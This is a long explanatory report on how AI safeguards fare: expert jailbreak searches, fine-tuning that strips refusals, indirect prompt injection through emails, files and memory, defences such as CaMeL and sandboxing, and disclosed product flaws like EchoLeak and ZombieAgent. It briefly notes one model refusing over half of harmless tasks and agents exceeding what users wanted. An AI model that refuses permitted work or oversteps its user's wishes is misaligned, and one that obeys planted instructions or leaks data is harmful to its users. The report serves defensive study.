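The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, usually in cooperation with the companies that make them. It has £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Because the institute does not sell models, its results are a useful check on the companies' own, although it depends on those companies for access.

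UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. However, the time needed to find them had risen sharply. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse from one model. For a model released six months later, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. UK AISI attributes such gains to extra layers of safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster repairs.

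These hours show how long specialists took, not how long an ordinary criminal would need. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer. The testers may also have privileged access. OpenAI says it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. An outsider would have none of this access and might lose their account after the first few attempts.

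Protection also varies by subject. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies compared five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on safeguards against biological weapons, and the subject has fewer innocent uses that a filter might block by mistake. Even there, UK AISI found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

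More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. UK AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its monitor cannot. Ball and colleagues' theorems about weak filters around strong models describe an extreme form of this problem.

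Results from 2026 are similar. UK AISI announced in February that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks and that its technique worked against the best-defended systems. In April, before the release of GPT-5.5, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request it had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but an error in the version it sent the institute prevented the institute from confirming that the changes worked.

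OpenAI says it searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a type of AI chip. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security software vendor summarising OpenAI's report. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

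FAR.AI got a very different result for the same model. In July 2026 it tried 1,500 attacks, built from publicly known techniques, on each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while more than $14,000 of searching found none for the other two.

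The results are compatible, because FAR.AI tested known techniques after the launch, while UK AISI's experts had looked for new ones before it. FAR.AI calls its test a floor. Passing means only that a model can withstand attacks anybody could look up, as the later bypass of Fable 5's classifier confirms. The gap between companies still matters to the public, because an attacker stopped by one provider can turn to another.

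A system can also resist jailbreaks well and still answer questions that some experts think it should refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology questions and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on the same test refused more than 90% of the high-risk questions. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which questions are too dangerous to answer, and a jailbreak test cannot resolve that disagreement.

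OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is in the model's own refusals, and the refusal rate does not measure how long an expert would need to find an attack among the remaining 8.5%.

Hours of expert work are probably the most informative measure available of a safeguard's strength, but they describe one search by a few people. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it within minutes until the provider fixes the weakness. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the first discovery.

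### Ten million requests

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% produces many refusals at a large provider, since it amounts to 5,000 in every 10 million requests. The rate includes both correct refusals and false positives, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many there were of each.

The share of blocked requests that are harmful depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are. As a hypothetical example, if 1 request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon and the system blocks 95% of those, the 10 million requests contain 100 harmful ones, and the system blocks 95 of them. The other 4,905 blocked requests are false positives, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful.

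The general formula is:

share of blocked requests that are harmful = (share of all requests that are harmful × share of those that the system blocks) ÷ share of all requests blocked

In the example this is (0.001% × 95%) ÷ 0.05% = 1.9%. A more sensitive classifier would hardly help. Even if it blocked every harmful request, the result would only rise to 2%. The assumed rate of harmful requests makes much more difference:

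| Assumed rate of harmful requests | Harmful requests in 10 million | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95 | 4,905 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 or 10 | About 4,990 | 0.2% |

A provider that closed an account after a single block would therefore punish mostly innocent people. A block is better used as a reason to look more closely at the account. OpenAI describes such a process for cybersecurity, in which accounts that pass a risk threshold go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then restrict the account, ask the user to apply for special access or, in more serious cases, ban the user.

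By the same arithmetic, a probe should not make the final decision. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, or 550,000 requests out of 10 million. Refusing all of them would have blocked 110 times as many requests as the complete system did.

False positives also fall unevenly. A toxicologist may see several in a day, while a person asking for recipes may never see one. If they were spread evenly, anyone who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Even the lower figure is 100 times the average for Anthropic's weapons classifiers on live traffic. The two figures concern different safeguards, but they illustrate that an average is a poor guide to a specialist's experience.

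Repeated blocks are therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem, because honest specialists trigger them too. Providers try to solve this by verifying specialists' identities. OpenAI gives verified security professionals fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has a similar programme, and it also relaxed a rule with Opus 5. According to NeuralTrust, everyone may now use the model to look for flaws in source code, as programmers do with their own work, but its safeguards still block searching finished programs for flaws without the source code, which is more often a step towards an attack.

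### When customers can retrain a hosted model

Providers that sell fine-tuning lose some of the protection that comes from keeping the weights private. Customers never get the weights, but their training examples can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. *TamperBench* later found a similar result for open-weight models.

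Providers can screen the customer's examples before training, and by 2025 moderation systems blocked many of the early methods. FAR.AI reported that year, in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, that screening was not enough. Its researchers fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to give detailed help with weapons and cyberattacks. UK AISI also lists fine-tuning access among the arrangements that may create weaknesses that are hard to repair.

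The provider can still test the retrained model before the customer uses it, and the customer's training does not alter a separate classifier. A probe is less certain to work because fine-tuning can change the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on Anthropic's own models, not on versions that a hostile customer had retrained. A provider that relies on probes would need to retest them on each customer's version or send all of that customer's traffic to the separate classifier, which costs more.

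## Tests of AI agents that read text written by attackers

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker was the user, but in prompt injection the user is the victim. It therefore matters less whether the user can access a safeguard and more what decides whether an action goes ahead: the model, a fixed rule outside the model, or the user.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to her colleague Tom. One message, a newsletter from a garden centre, contains a hidden instruction for any AI reader to send the garden centre a list of Maya's appointments. Sending the list would do little harm, but an assistant that follows this instruction might also follow one to send her passwords.

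### Why models confuse data with instructions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. A carelessly written web shop might paste whatever a customer types in the search box into such a command. A customer who typed a command instead of a product name could read or change the whole database, an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the customer's text, which the database treats as data and never runs. SQL injection became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins.

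A language model has no such blank. It receives the system prompt, Maya's request and the newsletter as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the newsletter as data and train the model to ignore instructions in marked text. These measures make the model less likely to follow the hidden line, but don't guarantee that it won't. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

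David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Maya's assistant is such a deputy if the garden centre tricks it into opening her calendar, which the garden centre cannot open itself. David C advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to restrict its actions through safeguards that don't rely on a language model. Because the weakness is inherent, nobody can guarantee that a model will resist, but experiments can measure how often models fail.

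### Training the model to ignore planted text

Researchers test a model's resistance by planting instructions in text the agent reads and measuring the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries them out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, running as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

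Even the lowest of these rates could be a serious problem. If a planted instruction worked on 0.5% of assistants, an attacker who sent it to 10,000 people would hijack about 50 of their assistants. The averages also include clumsy attempts, whereas an attacker would reuse methods that had already worked. Some of the competitors' methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

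Attackers can also succeed more often by trying repeatedly. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured 63% suggests that the model resisted firmly in some situations and weakly in others.

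How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered that 78.6% only to 57.1%.

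Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found that the largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in this area. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In late 2025, Anthropic had measured a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in a browser without extra safeguards and 1.4% with them.

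Even though no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could be as high as about 2%. An attacker may also find a kind of scenario that the testers left out.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare its models with OpenAI's. The models ran in Claude Code and Codex, the two companies' coding agents. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic and made ten attempts at each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that with the agents' approval checks switched off, 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models.

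Anthropic paid for this comparison and published it while promoting a product, but the gap is so large that the difference is probably real. Its size in ordinary use is less certain. The test left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks written for the newer models might succeed more often.

Customers have few other figures to compare. VentureBeat examined the safety documents for models released up to May 2026 and found that Anthropic had published prompt injection tests for four kinds of work, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Gray Swan's recurring public competition partly fills the gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built it with UK AISI, its US counterpart and several large developers, and held rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. The scenarios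 involve irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or unintended payments.

In Maya's case, a well-trained model would treat the hidden line as part of the newsletter and leave her appointments alone. If the model made a mistake and no other safeguard was in place, the garden centre would receive the list.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the mail

A fixed rule outside the model can prevent some actions even if the model is fooled. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains the parts of the system. For Maya's request, they would work as follows:

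1. The first model, the planner, sees Maya's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's mail, has it summarised and sends the result to Tom.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the mail without showing it to the planner.
3. The second model, the quarantined reader, writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything, whatever the newsletter tells it to do.
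4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where the information came from and who may read it.
5. Before the program uses a tool, a security policy checks the details of the request and their tags, then allows or refuses it. The policy is a short piece of code.

The planner finished the program before the newsletter was opened. The program has no step that sends Maya's appointments anywhere, and the hidden line in the newsletter cannot add one. This restores much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because the commands are fixed before the untrusted data arrives.

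The separation in the first three steps is not enough by itself. The hidden line could cause the reader to copy a private letter from Maya's hospital into the summary, which the program would then send to Tom as planned. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the quarantined reader quotes private notes in a reply. With tags, the policy can block sending Tom anything derived from a letter that only Maya may read. But it would also block a legitimate summary of mail that included the letter.

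Tags that follow only the data can miss information leaked by a program's choices. If a program sends one of two harmless messages depending on the contents of a private note, the choice of message reveals something about the note. CaMeL has a stricter mode that is meant to track such choices.

The system also cannot check whether a message is true. Suppose the program notifies Tom that a meeting is off if an email to Maya says so. Anyone who can email Maya can trigger that step with a false message, although they cannot add a new step.

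### CaMeL's results and costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, workplace chat and travel tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for systems in which a main agent gives work to several specialised ones. They made 949 attacks on each of five models, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and finally with an improved version that also protects the messages between agents.

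| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the reduction came from separating the plan from the data. The models that were easiest to fool benefited most. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the particular attacks tested, since every leading model has failed under stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low rate may partly reflect limited ability, because it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated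 the test with attacks.

All the attacks that still succeeded in the third column passed from one agent to another, so protecting each agent individually does not protect the whole system. Suppose Maya's main assistant sends a separate mail agent the message "send this to Tom", followed by the summary. The mail agent treats the whole message as coming from its user, so it trusts any instruction hidden in the summary. The improved version sends the instruction and the summary separately and hides the summary from the mail agent's planner.

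The main drawback of CaMeL is that agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Protecting the messages between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. One reason for the losses is that the planner must write a program to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so models that program better make fewer mistakes.

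Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a task's steps are sometimes written in the untrusted data itself. If Maya asked her assistant to do whatever her mail required, the planner would have to read the mail before it could write the program.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared CaMeL with nine other defences and found it the most effective overall. It also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. Their main finding concerns filters that look for planted instructions in text. Many tests reuse the same handwritten attacks, so a filter can do well by recognising their style. Ma and colleagues also used attacks that changed in response to the defence. The results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly vulnerable model, show the difference:

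| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions, partly using a model's judgement | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agent needed. Rules that track the origin of data, such as CaMeL's, have an advantage because rewording an attack does not change where it came from. They still depend on someone writing the right policy.

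Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. For more specific requests, the rates were between 43% and 64%. An attacker can make an extra to-do item look like all the others, so a filter has nothing suspicious to find. CaMeL's planner also has the most trouble with vague requests.

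### Asking the user

A simpler safeguard is to ask the user before the agent acts. By default, Claude Code has traditionally asked before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop reading a question they have seen many times.

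In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

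The testers may have been less careful than usual because a mistake in the test environment would not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, and people would have to be several times more careful with their own work to catch most dangerous commands.

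According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. Users who choose this mode are turning off a safeguard that protects them, so the earlier rule that users can safely control such safeguards doesn't always hold. A business can prevent this by locking the setting for all its employees.

If Maya's assistant followed the attacker's instructions in the newsletter, she would see a request to approve a message to the garden centre. She would probably notice something was wrong if this were the only request that morning, but if it were the fiftieth, she might approve it without reading the address.

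### Fewer questions

Asking for approval less often can make it more useful. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach and lets it work within those limits without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84% in the company's own use. Anthropic did not report how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

The sandbox lets commands change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. It needs both limits because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system and escape the network limit. The operating system enforces the limits, so a hijacked agent cannot get around them by producing persuasive text. It is acceptable for users to be able to change a safeguard on their own machine, but the agent must not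 be able to change it.

Anthropic warns that a sandboxed agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. If Maya's assistant ran in a sandbox that could contact only her company's mail server, it could not reach the garden centre's website, but it could still email the garden centre through that server. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only the commands the agent runs, not its file tools or its connections to outside services. To restrict those too, users have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

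Letting a classifier approve routine actions also reduces how often the agent has to ask the user. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the mail or web pages the agent has read, so text planted in them cannot influence the classifier directly. In Maya's case, the classifier would compare her request for a summary with the agent's proposal to send her appointments to a stranger, and should block the action.

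In the experiment with the testers, this classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Together, the figures imply that 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the person and the classifier. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. OpenAI's comparable mode reduced the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%, and OpenAI has since released a new version of it.

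Results on real mistakes are weaker. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. In those missed cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to working systems.

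### Permission checks on the server

The service that carries out an action can also run its own check. When an agent requests the payroll from a company's server, the server can check whether the user is allowed to see it. The server never reads the newsletter, so the hidden line can't affect this check. If Maya isn't allowed to open the payroll, her assistant can't open it either, even if the model follows the hidden line.

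In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested an AI in a business application, with 25 trials covering seven kinds of failure. When they switched off various safeguards in the layer between the AI and the application, the application's own permission checks still stopped most of the unsafe actions. In two trials, however, the AI changed the wrong record. The server accepted the request because it was in the correct form and the user had the right to change that record.

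With its safeguards on, the layer asked the user which record they meant and requested confirmation before sensitive changes. It allowed no unsafe actions, and the model completed 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 17 without the safeguards, partly because clearer error messages helped it correct itself. This was a small test of the researchers' own system, and it mainly covered the model's own mistakes rather than attacks. But an attacker who tricks a model into choosing the wrong record would get past an ordinary permission check in the same way.

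Maya's newsletter shows the same weakness. Maya is allowed to send her appointments to anyone, so a mail server that checks only her rights would deliver the message. The server needs a way to give the assistant fewer rights than Maya has. For example, it could let the assistant write only to her colleagues, which would allow the summary for Tom and block the message to the garden centre.

Anthropic applies this idea in the web version of Claude Code. The agent works in a sandbox that doesn't contain the user's real password or key for GitHub, a service where programmers store code, so a hijacked agent cannot steal them. The agent sends each change to a separate program, which adds the real key only after checking that the change is going to the permitted place.

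David C recommends a broader rule, taken from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot read Maya's calendar, so her assistant should not be able to read it while processing a stranger's mail. The rule would protect her appointments, but it would also stop the assistant from checking when she is free if a client writes to ask for a meeting.

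In the hardest cases, the attacker wants to misuse an action that the user has requested. Suppose Maya tells her assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and someone has changed the account number on it. She is allowed to make the payment and has asked for it, so neither a permission check nor a general question about whether to pay would reveal the problem. The bank could compare the account number with the one she used last time and ask her to confirm the change before sending the money.

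## Flaws that researchers have demonstrated in products in use

Security researchers also attack products already in use, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot assistants. A researcher typically sets up an account, plants instructions in a message or document that the assistant will read, and checks whether the assistant leaks the account's data. If the attack works, the researcher reports it to the vendor and usually waits for a fix before publishing.

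These demonstrations prove that an attack was possible on a live product, but not that anyone was harmed. They are also a poor guide to how often attacks would work, because researchers rarely publish their failures. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, is about a flaw in ChatGPT and is more open about failures than most such work. It describes several attempts that ChatGPT refused or only partly carried out before Radware found a version that succeeded every time.

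Many of those who found these flaws sell security products, and Radware ends its report by advertising its own protection for AI agents. Such companies have a reason to give flaws dramatic names and emphasise the worst outcome. The basic findings are still credible, because the vendors repaired six of the seven flaws described here. Some of the flaws are also in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose entries usually include a severity score from 0 to 10.

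### Seven flaws

Three of the products share the name Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a business's mail and documents, Copilot Personal is a chatbot for consumers, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code.

| Flaw and product | Entry point | What an attacker could reach | Safeguard that failed, and where it ran | Report and repair | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Company data the assistant was working with | Injection classifier and link removal, on Microsoft's servers | January 2025; May 2025 | Repaired it on its servers and said nobody had accessed sensitive data |
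| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | An email | Personal details in the user's mailbox | The model's refusals and limits on its browsing tool, on OpenAI's servers | 18 June 2025; early August 2025 | Repaired it, then acknowledged it on 3 September |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | An email or shared file | Mail, files, chat history and stored memories | Rules on web addresses and on the use of memory, on OpenAI's servers | 26 September 2025; 16 December 2025 | Repaired it |
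| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | A link to Copilot | Location, recent files and past conversations | A leak check on the first web request only, in Microsoft's hosted service | 31 August 2025; 13 January 2026 | Repaired it |
| Calendar flaw, Google Gemini | A calendar invitation | Summaries of private meetings | Calendar's privacy controls, on Google's servers | Repair before 19 January 2026 | Added protections |
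| Chat-history leak, Grok | Encrypted instructions | Chats and personal details | Text filters, on xAI's servers | 3 June 2026; no repair by 20 August | Gave no date for a repair |
| Editable settings file, GitHub Copilot | Source code, a web page or other text | Control of the programmer's computer | Approval requests, on the user's machine | 29 June 2025; 12 August 2025 | Issued an update |

Each of the six flaws that leaked data combined access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and describes EchoLeak as an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products. A vendor can in principle prevent such a leak by removing any one of the three. This is often more practical than making the model ignore every hidden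 instruction, which nobody can guarantee.

The EchoLeak attack got past two safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered that a single email could cause Copilot to disclose company data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to follow a link or open an attachment. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection and a safeguard that removes links. Both safeguards ran on Microsoft's servers, but the attacker only had to write an email that got past them.

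Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3, and NIST, the US standards institute, rated it at 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both judged that an attacker could easily expose confidential data. Only Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot itself and a limited ability to alter data.

### Leaks that the customer cannot see

A customer's own defences had some chance of detecting EchoLeak. Radware explains that attacks of this type send data out when the assistant displays something from the attacker's website, such as an image. The user's browser fetches the image, so a company that monitors its employees' browsers could in principle notice the request.

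ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. A user could connect it to Gmail and ask for a report on the day's mail. If one of the messages came from an attacker, it could make Deep Research take personal details from the others and send them to the attacker's website. Nothing about the theft appeared on the user's screen, and because the browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers, the stolen data did not pass through the user's computer or company network.

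If Maya's mail assistant had this flaw, the provider's servers would send her appointments to the garden centre, and her company's firewall would record only an ordinary connection to the provider.

OpenAI had protected the more familiar route by restricting the addresses from which ChatGPT would display images, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the addresses that the agent could open. The agent refused to open suspicious addresses only some of the time. A fixed list of permitted websites, like the one in Claude Code's sandbox, would have been more dependable. But it would suit a research agent badly, because the agent has to find websites that nobody has listed in advance.

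Customers can reduce the damage beforehand by connecting fewer services. They can also strip hidden text from mail before the agent reads it, although Radware considers this far less effective against attacks that turn a trusted agent against its user. It recommends monitoring whether the agent's actions match the user's request. Radware was about to sell a product for protecting agents, but the advice is sound. Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar comparison.

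The provider also holds most of the evidence about whether anyone exploited a flaw. Microsoft said that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation three days after publication. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders have little independent evidence to check them against. They have even less for ShadowLeak, because a victim's logs would look normal.

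Providers also decide how much to disclose about repairs. OpenAI repaired ShadowLeak without telling Radware and acknowledged the flaw about a month later. Microsoft follows a better practice and publishes CVE entries for flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. In an August 2026 entry for another Copilot flaw, Microsoft said the entry's purpose was transparency. A business can at least learn from such an entry that its data was at risk, and then review what its assistants were able to read.

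### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

A fix on the provider's servers protects every user at once. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft's customers did not have to install anything to be safe from EchoLeak. But a fix that is too narrow leaves every user exposed in the same way.

OpenAI's first fix for the ShadowLeak attack was too narrow. In the original attack, the agent added stolen details to a web address before opening it, so OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given. This blocked ShadowLeak, according to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, but Radware got around it with modest effort.

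Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the new rule controlled what an address contained, but an agent can also leak information through its choice of which addresses to open. A stranger's email could still cause the agent to contact the stranger's website, and OpenAI had blocked only one way of using that contact to steal data. CaMeL's stricter mode is meant to catch leaks through the choice of address.

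ZombieAgent also put more data at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub among the services from which ChatGPT could leak information. Radware showed that an attack could spread by collecting addresses from the victim's inbox and sending the same email to each one.

The attack could also outlast one conversation, because ChatGPT stores facts about its users in a memory that it uses in later chats. Radware planted instructions in this memory through a shared file, and ChatGPT then leaked data each time the user wrote to it. OpenAI had anticipated part of this problem and blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterwards.

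In another test, Radware changed a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which caused the chatbot to give harmful and misleading health advice. No data had to leave OpenAI's servers, so even a perfect safeguard against leaks would not have prevented this.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. The company that handles such reports for OpenAI reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI repaired the flaw on 16 December. The second repair restricted which links from emails the agent may open, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*). This rule is broader than the first because it limits where a stranger can send the agent, whatever the address contains. If it applies only to links in emails, OpenAI would need another rule for links in shared files.

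### Checks on one request or one route

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports a similar gap in Copilot Personal. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own website, which opened Copilot with the attacker's request already filled in. Copilot then carried out the request as if the victim had typed it. The attacker could ask where the victim lived or which files the victim had opened that day, and the leak continued even after the victim closed the chat.

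Copilot had a safeguard to prevent such leaks, but it applied only to the first web request. Varonis, another security company, suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast. As an invented example, if a check takes a fifth of a second and a task needs ten web requests, checking all ten adds two seconds. Checking only the first adds a fifth of a second but leaves the other nine unprotected. Anthropic's probes also address the overhead of running checks.

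Microsoft received the report of Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and fixed it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines (2026). Varonis says business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. In June 2026, however, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a one-click attack on the business product. The Next Web reports that the attack worked despite the extra safeguards this version is supposed to have. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated SearchLeak and that customers do not need to take any action.

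Another flaw in Copilot Personal, CoSnitch, also let attackers use a specially made link to expose information, in this case from services the victim had connected to Copilot. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026, according to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026). The fix came seven months after Microsoft repaired Reprompt in January.

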